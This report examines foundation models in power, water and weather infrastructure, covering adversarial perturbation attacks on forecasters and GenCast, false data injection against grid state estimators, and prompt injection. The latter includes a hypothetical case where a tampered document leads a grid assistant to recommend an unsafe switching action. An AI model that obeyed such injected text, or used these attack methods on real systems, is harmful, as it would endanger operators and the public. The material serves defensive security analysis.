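# Foundation models in critical infrastructure: adversarial attacks, unfamiliar conditions and limited interpretability

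## Where infrastructure operators use foundation models, and three ways the models fail

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developer pretrains on broad data and others reuse for many tasks, with or without further training. The language model behind ChatGPT is a familiar example, but developers now also build foundation models of weather and electricity demand. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and communications, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Operators run the physical equipment in these systems through operational technology (OT), which consists of the computers, sensors and controllers that measure pressure or voltage and open valves or breakers.

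Weather services, power companies and grid operators have begun to adopt foundation models, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that adoption is moving faster than the safeguards. The models have three known weaknesses. An attacker can choose an input that produces a wrong output, accuracy can drop in conditions unlike the training data, and people often cannot find out why a model gave a particular answer. How much these weaknesses matter depends on where operators use the models and what the outputs can affect.

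### Four kinds of model in use

The best-documented use is in weather forecasting. A conventional forecast starts from an analysis, a best estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and a supercomputer uses the equations of physics to calculate how that state will change. An AI weather model starts from the same analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used roughly a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Version 2 went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

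ECMWF trains AIFS in the usual two stages. For the version that produces a range of possible forecasts, it lists 300,000 steps of pretraining on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2022, then 7,900 steps of fine-tuning, meaning further training on data from the system where the model will work. The US weather agency, NOAA, skipped most of the first stage. Its AI forecasting system, launched in December 2025, is Google DeepMind's GraphCast fine-tuned on NOAA's own data (Shi, 2026). "Foundation model" is a slightly loose term for a model trained only on weather, but it fits this kind of reuse.

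Utilities want these forecasts because demand changes with temperature. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is adopting WeatherNext 2, a newer Google weather model. Google Cloud (2026) presented this as a deployment, but Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* reports that the utility and Google are still building the custom forecasting model, and that Santee Cooper has yet to test its new financial-planning tool in production. Announcements in this field tend to come before the tools are in use.

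Time-series forecasters do a more general job, using past readings, such as hourly demand at a substation, to predict the next ones. Developers pretrain them on series from many fields so that users can immediately forecast a new series without training the model on data from their own system, which is called zero-shot use. Google Cloud's *Charging up* reports that NextEra Energy, the parent of Florida Power & Light, is deploying Google's open-source forecaster TimesFM 2.5 together with WeatherNext 2 to improve studies of whether a grid would stay within its limits if a line or generator failed. This is a supplier's account of its customer, so it is weaker evidence than a weather service's notice about its own system.

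Pretrained grid solvers are further from use in control rooms. A power-flow calculation finds the voltages and line flows across a grid from its loads and generation. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits. Conventional software solves the equations by repeated approximation, whereas a pretrained solver would give the answer in one pass. No operator appears to have announced one in live use. The nearest thing is NextEra's Grid Composer, which compares the company's manual decisions about which plants to run with an AI-optimised alternative. Rich Argentieri, president of NextEra Analytics, said at a roundtable covered by Power Magazine that the tool had saved customers more than $20 million by early September 2026. He didn't mention a pretrained power-flow model inside it, so the savings don't indicate how well such a model would perform.

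Field crews already use language-model assistants. Florida Power & Light's technicians, who make up 85% to 90% of the workforce according to Argentieri, use voice-activated tools to look up torque specifications and work orders. Control rooms are adopting them more slowly. California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, began a pilot in 2025 that uses large language models to help manage requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. It has hundreds of these planned outages to handle, according to GovTech. The vendor, OATI, first held months of listening sessions with more than 200 grid staff, then trained the tool on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. Some assistants are agents, meaning they can also call other software and carry out several steps without a new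 instruction for each.

### How much authority the model has

The problem that a model's error causes depends on how the operator uses the model. In advisory use, the model informs a person, so an error might be a wrong answer about a torque setting. In approved use, it proposes an action that a person must approve first. In closed-loop use, it acts directly on equipment, so an error might be a wrong command to a breaker.

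Weather forecasts and the technicians' look-up tools are advisory. The California pilot comes closer to approved use, since the software helps grid staff process requests that they decide on. Grid Composer is harder to classify because Argentieri's description doesn't make clear whether a dispatcher signs off on each schedule. Santee Cooper's finance chief, Tami Wilson, told reporters that human operators will remain accountable. But she also said that the utility will have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, and Utility Dive got no immediate answer when it asked which ones.

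None of the grid and weather examples above is clearly closed-loop. Hatzivasilis, Ioannidis and Hamon describe the clearest closed-loop example, a smart watering system in which sensors measure soil conditions, AI-based logic works out how much water the plants need, and actuators open the valves with no person in between. They present it as a test case for securing foundation models in environmental work, though they do not show that the system runs one.

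That is only partly reassuring. A utility will still buy power according to an advisory forecast if its staff have no better forecast to compare it with. And a person who must approve hundreds of proposals may stop reading them closely. The US energy laboratory NLR is prototyping a control-room assistant, eGridGPT, partly because operators can face so many alarms. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) gives a figure of 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At that rate, operators can have formal authority over decisions without really controlling them.

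### An attacker picks the input

Outsiders can sometimes change an infrastructure model's output by tampering with the sources of its input. An attacker who controls a soil sensor in the watering system can open the valves by reporting dry ground, without any access to the model. Attackers can also tamper with documents that a model reads. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical case in which a transmission company uses a vendor's assistant for fault diagnosis and maintenance planning. The assistant retrieves manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired operator, short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure.

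A broken sensor produces more or less arbitrary errors, while an adversarial attacker searches for the error that does the most damage and looks the least suspicious. A model's average accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence of how well it will perform under attack.

### The conditions change

The second weakness, distribution shift, is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. It can occur without an attacker. ECMWF's 2026 upgrade of its physics-based system is an unusually clear example. The AI models start from that system's analysis, so the upgrade also changed their input.

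Before the switch, ECMWF ran five AI models on two months of the new analysis and compared the results with those from the old one. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that the physics-based forecasts improved. Two AI models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, did about as well as before. GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS v1.1 got worse. Fine-tuning had made those three more accurate on the old analysis but also more dependent on its details. GraphCast began to forecast colder air over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the new system treats sea ice differently.

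ECMWF responded by adding five months of prototype data from the new system to the fine-tuning of AIFS, and switched both systems on the same day. This helped a good deal, but some damage remained. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in Arctic near-surface temperature were about 30% larger than before when each version was scored against its own analysis. The loss was less evident against observations.

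The trigger was a benign change in the input. Nothing had broken, there was no freak storm, and the new input was better than the old by ECMWF's measures.

### The operator cannot see why

If an assistant recommends that a grid operator approve a request to take a line out of service, the engineer on duty will want to know which procedure the assistant consulted, whether that procedure was current, and whether the recommendation accounts for another line that is already out. Someone can trace conventional software's recommendation to the rule that produced it, but a large neural network generates text from a great many numerical parameters acting together, so there is no such rule to trace.

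One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that few utilities could reconstruct afterwards what material an AI system had used, what action it took and why. Better logging would record the material and the action, but it would not explain the reasons. That is the problem of interpretability, the degree to which people can find out why a model produced an output. Limited interpretability also makes the other two weaknesses worse, because an engineer who cannot see the reasons for an answer has a harder time telling an attack or an unfamiliar condition from a good but surprising recommendation.

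### What foundation models change

Utilities used machine learning long before foundation models, and a small network that one company trains on its own demand data can have all three weaknesses. The difference with a foundation model is that many operators can reuse it, so they can share the same weaknesses.

The parameters, or weights, of a purpose-built forecaster usually stay inside the company that trained it. ECMWF, by contrast, publishes AIFS v2 for anyone to download, and NOAA fine-tuned publicly available GraphCast weights. An attacker can therefore rehearse on the same model that an agency runs, or on a close relative, with full knowledge of the parameters. This is a white-box attack; a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Keeping the weights secret would stop attackers from studying the model this way, but it seems to stop operators from studying it too. The National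 Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) warns that proprietary weights often prevent rigorous verification, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues credit open models with letting forecasters build trust in the method.

To build a local forecaster, a utility had to collect its own data, train on part of it and test on the rest, so the model was tested on local conditions before it was used. A pretrained forecaster can be used zero-shot, without local training, so this test happens only if someone decides to run it. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from the power industry's research institute, advises system operators to validate AI weather models. Local training is not a complete answer either, because in ECMWF's experiment the fine-tuned models were the ones whose performance suffered.

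Utilities now also share models and tools. NextEra and Santee Cooper both use WeatherNext 2 and an agent platform from Google, and NextEra sells its optimisation tools to other utilities. A flaw that once would have stayed within one company can now affect many at the same time, a risk engineers call common-mode failure.

### What infrastructure changes

Infrastructure operators can't withdraw a bad model as easily as a web company, which can do so within the hour. Thapa and colleagues list the constraints: operation is continuous, testing windows are short, new software must work with old equipment, and operators see only part of what their systems are doing. Much AI-security research instead assumes offline evaluation, transparent models and controlled test environments.

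ECMWF could run a two-month comparison because a forecast does not alter the weather, so an old model and a new one can run side by side on the same data. But a controller changes the system it measures. Engineers can simulate its effects, or run it without letting it control anything and log what it would have done, but neither method shows how the real equipment would have responded. The National Academies report notes that control and protection functions must also meet strict deadlines, so a correct answer that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one.

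A bad command to protective equipment can act within seconds, while a bad forecast takes effect over hours and mainly costs money. Wilson said that an error of one degree can shift Santee Cooper's needs by about 100 megawatts, and that on the coldest winter day the replacement power can cost up to $100,000 an hour, or about $1,000 per megawatt-hour. Pendleton and colleagues contrast utilities with banking, where a failed model might mean an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could leave people without power or water. That contrast is fair for closed-loop control, but the uses that operators have made public are mostly advisory, and the consequences of a single error there are probably closer to Wilson's figure than to a blackout.

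### What the public record shows

It is hard to establish how often such models have already disrupted a service. Thapa and colleagues surveyed 226 sources and found that public evidence was uneven across sectors. The fewest sources, 23, covered failures that spread from one system to another, while 157 covered new capabilities for attack and defence. Their grid-assistant case is hypothetical, and although ECMWF's degradation was real, staff caught it before the switch.

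The evidence for all three weaknesses in infrastructure comes mainly from experiments with benchmarks, simulated grids and archived data. The thin record of failures in operation does not show that the models are reliable. New York's Public Service Commission, for example, cannot yet count failures because it is still finding out where the models are used. On 17 September 2026 it ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. And if most utilities cannot reconstruct what an AI system read and did, an outage that began with a model's error could easily be recorded as a bad forecast or an operator's mistake.

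## Attacks that alter measurements: load and weather forecasts

A load forecasting model might take the past few days of meter readings as input, and a weather model takes temperature, wind and pressure at points around the globe. Someone who can falsify some of these measurements can change the forecast. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker chooses to make the output wrong in a way that serves them. Researchers have changed forecasts substantially with such perturbations, but their results depend heavily on how much they let the attacker change the input.

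### The worst change within a budget

Let x be the list of readings, f the forecaster and δ the list of changes that the attacker adds. An attacker who simply wants a bad forecast looks for the δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), f(x)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i

Here L measures the distance between two forecasts. The perturbation budget consists of the limit ε and any limit on how many readings the attacker may change. An attacker who wants a particular false forecast y, such as half of tomorrow's expected demand, minimises L(f(x + δ), y) within the same budget. Neither version requires the attacker to know actual future demand, because both compare one forecast with another.

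A simple forecaster shows why the pattern of the changes matters so much. Suppose it predicts the next hour's demand as a weighted sum of the last 128 hourly readings, with a weight of +0.05 on 74 of them and −0.05 on the other 54. The weights add up to 1, so steady demand of 1,000 MW produces a forecast of 1,000 MW. If an attacker can change each reading by up to 50 MW, the forecast rises most when they raise every reading with a positive weight and lower every reading with a negative one. Each change then adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 MW to the forecast, for a total of 128 × 2.5 = 320 MW.

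If faulty meters added or subtracted 50 MW at random, most of the errors would cancel out. The typical size of a sum of n random errors grows only with √n, so the forecast would move by about 2.5 × √128, or 28 MW. Even a calibration fault that added 50 MW to every reading would move the forecast by only 50 MW. At Santee Cooper's peak winter price of about $1,000 per megawatt-hour, a shortfall of 320 MW would cost $320,000 an hour.

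In this example, the worst case is √128, or about 11, times as bad as the typical random case. For a linear forecaster with n inputs, this ratio can be at most √n. A global weather model can take five million values, for which √n is above 2,000. This helps explain how a model can pass a test with random noise and still fail badly under attack.

A neural network's sensitivity to each reading varies with the input. The gradient measures that sensitivity for a given input, by giving the amount the output would change if each reading rose slightly. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient directly. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the readings a little in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the allowed limit, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A black-box attacker has to find the harmful direction by trying changes and watching the output,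 which takes many queries.

### Six pretrained forecasters under attack

In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six pretrained forecasters on eight public datasets, including electricity demand and solar output. In the main experiments, each model received 128 past readings and made a zero-shot forecast. The attacker could change the most recent 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the readings by at most 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the series, giving 16 attack budgets. The white-box attack used projected gradient descent (PGD). The main black-box attack, SimBA, tries changes in random directions and keeps those that make the forecast worse.

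They scored each attack by its relative error deviation, which is the error the attack adds divided by the error without the attack. A score of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 1 means it doubled the error. The table gives the scores for electricity and solar data, averaged over the 16 budgets.

| Model | Electricity, white-box | Electricity, black-box | Solar, white-box | Solar, black-box |
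|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.05 | not run | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.53 | not run | 1.64 |

TimesFM did far worse than the others. On electricity data, the white-box attack multiplied its error by about 28. Its error without an attack was about 27% of average demand, so the attacked forecasts must have been wrong by roughly seven and a half times average demand. This is good evidence that the model is unstable, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could gain, because no dispatcher would act on a forecast that far off.

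Attacks that steer the forecast are more worrying in practice. White-box attacks that aimed to halve the forecast closed about 70% of the gap between the original forecast and the target for TimesFM, and about 60% for Moirai. Black-box attacks closed 61% for TimesFM and 69% for TabPFN-TS. These figures are averages over datasets and attack budgets. UniTS's forecasts moved away from the target under both attacks. Changing only one part of the forecast was harder. White-box attacks that tried this closed less than half the gap for TimesFM and pushed the forecasts of TimeMoE and UniTS further from the target.

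A low score in the table may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. The black-box attack did more damage to TimeMoE than the white-box attack did, on both datasets. But a white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so the true white-box worst case must be at least as bad as the black-box result, and PGD failed to find it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PGD failed because TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its sub-networks, which disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort their inputs into bins, which makes standard gradient attacks impractical, so they were tested only against the black-box attack, which gives the attacker less access to the model. UniTS had low scores against both attacks. Zhang and colleagues credit its training on several tasks at once, but that is a conjecture.

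The researchers also found that lengthening the history from 128 readings to 512 made forecasts more accurate without an attack but raised the error under a white-box attack more than sevenfold. Part of that increase comes from the attacker changing more readings, because the attack altered half of the history in both cases, or 256 readings instead of 64.

Larger versions of a model were generally easier to attack with gradients, though size made no consistent difference to black-box attacks. TimesFM was an exception, as its 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the larger version forecast poorly to begin with, which makes any relative increase in error look smaller. The position of the altered readings mattered more consistently than model size. Readings just before the forecast had the most influence,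 and staff have had the least time to check them.

### Whether the changes are small

Zhang and colleagues write that even minimal perturbations can do serious damage, but most of the perturbation limits they use are hard to call minimal. One problem is that they scale the limit by the variance of the readings, which is in squared units, so the size of the limit depends on the unit of measurement. If demand has a standard deviation of 200 MW, its variance is 40,000, and a limit of a quarter of the variance is 10,000 MW, or fifty standard deviations. In gigawatts, the variance of the same series is 0.04, and the limit is 0.01 GW, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. The limit has a stable meaning only if the software first rescales the readings to a standard deviation of 1, which makes the variance 1 as well.

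Even then, the largest budget lets the attacker move all 128 readings by a full standard deviation, which is as large as the ordinary variation in the series. The smallest budget, a quarter of a standard deviation on the last 32 readings, is closer to what an attacker might do undetected. Untargeted attacks did more damage with larger budgets, so the averages over all 16 budgets overstate the damage possible with the smallest.

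The attacker in such experiments also has unrealistic freedom. An hourly forecaster uses the noon reading in its 1 p.m., 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. forecasts. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attacks calculate a separate perturbation for each input sample, so they could add 50 MW to the noon reading for one forecast and subtract 50 MW from it for the next. A real attacker who falsifies a stored reading has to use the same false value for every forecast. *INTARG* (2026) criticizes most studies for giving the attacker the full history. Its own attack, tested on two power-related forecasting tasks, works on data as they arrive and changes only the few time steps expected to have the most effect.

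Corrupted readings from one meter could plausibly lead to a financial loss. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) considers a virtual power plant, a group of small generators, batteries and flexible loads that an operator trades as if it were one plant. In its scenario, the corrupted readings come from a meter at the edge of the network and bias a local forecast, and the operator then makes a wrong decision in the electricity market. The forecasters in the paper are TimesFM, TimeGPT and TimeLLM.

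Pretrained models can also do badly when no attacker has optimised the errors in their input data. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, such as disruptions to the usual cycles or to how series move together. On clean data, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the best, with mean squared errors between 0.5 and 0.7. On faulty data, they had the three highest average errors, between 153 and 166. *TS-Fault* suggests that these models rely heavily on patterns learned in pretraining, such as regular cycles, and cannot recover when a fault disrupts those patterns. The result does not measure resistance to attack, but it is evidence against assuming that pretraining on more data makes a forecaster more robust.

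These results do not establish how vulnerable today's deployments are. NextEra is deploying TimesFM 2.5, but Zhang and colleagues tested earlier versions, and there appear to be no published attack results for 2.5.

### False storms in GenCast

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes the best-known attack on an AI weather model. The attack targets GenCast, a Google model that produces a set of possible forecasts. GenCast starts each 12-hour step from random noise and removes the noise in stages, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere. Calculating a gradient through every stage would take too much computing power, so the researchers approximated the process with two stages at a time. Two older attacks, developed for similar image and robotics models, used only one stage at a time and never reached the threshold for extreme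 wind or rain.

The researchers chose 100 cities at random from the 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random date in 2022 for each. They then altered the input from two days before that date to produce false forecasts of extreme wind, heat or rain in the city. They counted a forecast as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold derived from the largest departures in past years.

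The paper bases the attack's noise budget on what one satellite might contribute. About 100 weather satellites feed ECMWF's analysis, so an average satellite should account for about 1% of the observation error. To be conservative, the paper caps the increase in noise at 0.25%. The abstract says that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiments 0.1% is a level of noise, and the attack makes small changes across the whole global grid of 65,160 points.

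The changes are also larger than they look from the percentages. The variances of independent errors add, so raising total noise by 0.25% requires adding noise with a standard deviation of √(1.0025² − 1), or about 7% of the existing noise, which is still small but nearly thirty times 0.25%. That appears to be what the researchers did, since *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) gives the budget in the original code as 0.07 in normalised units.

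At the full budget, the attack added an average of 30.7 metres per second to the forecast wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature and 221 mm to the rain over 12 hours. A much smaller attack was enough to cross the extreme threshold, with a noise increase of about 0.08% for wind and heat and less than 0.05% for rain. Cities near the equator were somewhat easier targets.

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide real disasters. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they altered the input two and a half days before the peak to lower the forecast wind at the true landfall site and raise it at another. The predicted track no longer reached New Orleans. For Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the altered forecast showed the storm raining itself out over the ocean, a plausible outcome that could have left people on the coast unprepared. The attack on the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing. It removed the heat but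 left summer temperatures of 5 °C to 10 °C around the North Sea, which forecasters would question.

An attacker who wants money would probably avoid such extremes, because nobody would find a forecast three degrees too warm strange. At Santee Cooper's 100 MW per degree, a false forecast with that error could leave the utility about 300 MW short on a winter morning.

The researchers used a statistical test for extra noise to see whether a weather service could detect the tampering. They assumed that the service knew the normal noise level exactly, but the test would still have caught only 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the heat attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. These rates are for changes just large enough to produce an extreme forecast. The full-budget changes behind the 24.6 °C figure would be easier to catch. The test measures only the total amount of noise, not its pattern.

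The attack may be detectable from the pattern of changes it makes. Ueyama and colleagues were studying how to reduce real rainfall by nudging the atmosphere, and they ran Imgrund and colleagues' attack as a comparison. Across all 219 extreme-rain events that met their threshold in 2022, the attack cut the forecast rain in the target area by an average of 95%. But its changes to wind and temperature were largest high in the atmosphere, where they should have little influence on this kind of rain. In some cases the forecast rain vanished without any increase nearby, whereas a real disturbance would be expected to move some of it elsewhere. A check for physically odd patterns might therefore detect the attack better than a check on total noise, though Ueyama and colleagues did not build one.

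### From the model's grid to a real satellite

Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker has GenCast's parameters, which is realistic for the many weather models with public weights. A black-box attack, which doesn't use the parameters, typically needs at least 1,000 queries, and these would take about 500 days on an operational model with a 12-hour step. An attacker could instead design the attack on a different public model, but it may not work on the target. When Ueyama and colleagues fed changes designed for GenCast into GraphCast, forecast rainfall decreased in their examples from India and Brazil, but not by enough in the one from Japan. Fine-tuning a public model, as NOAA did with GraphCast, might also make attacks designed on the original less effective, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

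The assumption about where the attacker intervenes is weaker. The experiments alter the finished analysis that goes into the model, but a real attacker would control raw observations, such as the radiation that a satellite detects. Weather services merge these observations with data from many other instruments and with an earlier forecast. This process, called data assimilation, might dilute the false data or turn it into a different pattern. The attack also calculates its changes from the finished analysis, and by then it is too late to alter the observations that went into it.

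Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they skip the assimilation step but argue that their noise budget is conservative. They add that developers are working on AI systems that forecast directly from raw observations, which would let an attacker calculate changes to individual observations. They also note that services issue new forecasts at every step, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it. Their experiments show that GenCast is extremely sensitive to its input, but not yet that someone with one satellite could exploit this.

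Later attacks try to make the false input more realistic or the target more useful to an attacker. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who creates a false forecast of heavy rain over a farming region to influence crop prices. The method separates the input into broad patterns and fine detail and mostly changes the detail, which preserves more of the natural pattern in space and time. It is about as effective as other attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) targets the storm track instead of the weather map. The attack passes GraphCast's forecasts to a program that finds cyclones, and in one example it diverts the predicted path of Hurricane Maria towards a region with many oil refineries.

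A simpler attack, which requires access to a sensor but no model, may be more likely. Deng, Santos and colleagues mention that French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris after unusual spikes in the readings coincided with profitable bets on the weather.

### Whether physics-based forecasts are as sensitive

Some researchers treat this sensitivity as peculiar to AI. In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) altered the input to FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia, in two ways, each by roughly 5%. Random changes made little difference to the forecast, while changes along the gradient badly distorted the winds. The researchers describe failure under such small changes as "completely unseen in classical methods".

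Meteorologists have long known that small errors in the starting conditions can grow into large errors in the forecast. To find the worst ones, they calculate which change to the starting conditions, within a size limit, moves the forecast furthest. An attacker solves the same optimisation problem. ECMWF uses a simplified version of this calculation to generate the range of starting conditions for its physics-based forecasts. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) presents a method that works for both physics-based and AI models, and uses it to find fast-growing errors in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei.

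Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, calculated the most damaging input change for an AI model, FuXi, and fed the same change into WRF, a widely used physics-based model. The change was about as large as the normal error in an analysis, and they filtered out detail finer than about 200 km. Both models had originally forecast the track of Typhoon Chanthu to within 100 km for five days. With the altered input, the forecast track moved by more than 1,400 km by day five in both. Across 12 typhoons, changes calculated this way grew faster than random ones in both models.

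So a physics-based forecast can also go badly wrong after a well-chosen change, partly because the atmosphere itself is unstable. The attack on GenCast seems to exploit quirks of the network as well as these real instabilities. Its changes were around 7% of the normal error and had only two days to take effect. The size of the change mattered a good deal in Pu and colleagues' experiments, where halving the amplitude, and so quartering the energy, reduced the shift in Chanthu's track to less than 400 km. The odd patterns that Ueyama and colleagues found also suggest that the attack exploits quirks of the network. Running the altered input through a physics-based model would test this. Ueyama and colleagues leave that for future work, and they warn that changes which violate the balance between wind, pressure and temperature may die away in such a model.

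Comparisons with random noise can also mislead, because an attack that is smaller than the noise in total can be larger at the values it alters. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet by altering only surface temperature and report that the changes were smaller than random noise that the model can withstand. The changes had 56.5% of the noise's total size in a worldwide attack and 10.5% in one confined to a patch over South America. But the noise covered all 20 weather variables everywhere. Spread over only the values that the attacker altered, the changes work out at about 2.5 times the noise for the worldwide attack and about twice the noise for the regional one. The regional attack also failed to reproduce the temperature pattern that the researchers wanted, possibly because the model mixes in information from surrounding areas.

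Random noise can disrupt some AI weather models. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) added strong random noise to the input of six models. The error levelled off in Aurora, Pangu-Weather and SFNO, but in GraphCast it grew exponentially at first. The noise severely disturbed the forecasts of both GraphCast and AIFS, which matter most for public forecasts because NOAA and ECMWF run versions of them.

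AI and physics-based models differ most clearly in how much effort it takes to find a harmful change. For a physics-based model, scientists usually have to write a second program that traces errors backwards, which takes a lot of time and resources. Neural network software does this tracing automatically. Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack on GenCast took 14.1 seconds per event. Pu and colleagues' results imply that a change calculated with little computation on an AI model could also mislead a physics-based one. If both forecasts start from the same falsified analysis, their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

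### False readings that pass a grid's consistency check

Grid operators do not take meter readings at face value. Their software, a state estimator, checks whether the readings are consistent with one another and with the physics of the network. In the DC approximation, a simplified linear version of the power-flow equations, the relationship is

z = Hx + e

The list z holds the measurements, such as the power flowing along each line. The unknown state x holds the voltage angle at each bus, a point where lines meet. The matrix H comes from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of the lines, and e is meter error. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings by minimising the sum of the squared differences between z and Hx̂. The residual is r = z − Hx̂, and a large residual suggests a faulty or false reading.

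An attacker can evade this check by adding a set of changes a that is consistent with the physics, meaning that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The readings become z + Hc, and the best-fitting state becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before, so the check gives the same result even though the estimated state is now false. Power engineers call this false data injection.

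In a network of three buses, each pair is connected by a line with a reactance of 1. Reactance measures how strongly a line resists changes in alternating current. With a reactance of 1, the flow along a line equals the difference between the voltage angles at its ends, so the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 plus the flow from bus 2 to bus 3 must equal the direct flow from bus 1 to bus 3. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds a = (−0.1, 0, 0) or a = (−0.1, 0, 0.1) to the three readings.

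| Line | True flow | One false reading | Two matching false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Route through bus 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With one false reading, the route through bus 2 appears to carry 0.7 and the direct line 0.8, which cannot both be right. The estimator spreads the mismatch over the three meters, leaving a residual of about 0.033 on each, which will raise an alarm if the meters are normally more accurate than that. With two matching false readings, the totals agree. In this case a = Hc, where c raises the voltage angle at bus 2 by 0.1 and leaves the angle at bus 3 unchanged. If one unit is 100 MW, demand appears to fall from 20 MW to zero at bus 2 and rise from 110 MW to 120 MW at bus 3. A load forecaster that uses these estimates would then base its forecasts on a false demand history.

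The residual check doesn't limit the size of such an attack, because no value of c triggers it. Other checks might detect that demand at a whole substation had vanished. The attacks on forecasters described above limit the size of each change but don't require the readings to be consistent with each other. If the false readings had to pass through a state estimator before reaching the forecaster, an attacker would need to keep the changes small and the readings consistent. Experiments that let every reading vary independently therefore probably overstate the danger to forecasters of this kind.

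Extra meters make the attack harder. If the operator also measured the power entering or leaving the network at each of the three buses, the same deception would require falsifying five of the six readings consistently. The attacker also needs an accurate H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service. Real networks follow nonlinear equations, so false readings calculated from the linear version may leave a small mismatch.

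Comparing each sensor's readings with its own past could catch some attacks that the residual misses. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes TimesFM as a second detector for attacks designed to evade a check based on a physical model. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next values from its history, and a reading far from the prediction is suspicious even if it agrees with all the other sensors. The detector needs no model of the plant and no local training. But TimesFM forecasts each sensor separately, so it cannot check whether the sensors agree, and an attacker who shifted the readings slowly might also shift the predictions. Zhang and colleagues also found TimesFM the easiest to mislead of the forecasters they tested.

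## Attacks through text: language-model assistants and agents

The attacks on forecasters and state estimators alter numbers. Control-room and field assistants also read text, such as manuals, tickets and alarm messages. An attacker who can write some of that text may be able to change what the assistant does through prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can be much easier than attacking a forecaster, because the attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient.

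### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant about a fault. The software joins the developer's standing instructions s, the engineer's question q and the retrieved documents d into one long sequence. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, each time calculating

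P(next token | s, q, d, answer so far)

This calculation does not distinguish s as a command from d as evidence. Developers can label the documents, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this joining of sources, which leaves the model with no reliable way to identify who wrote each part or what authority the writer had.

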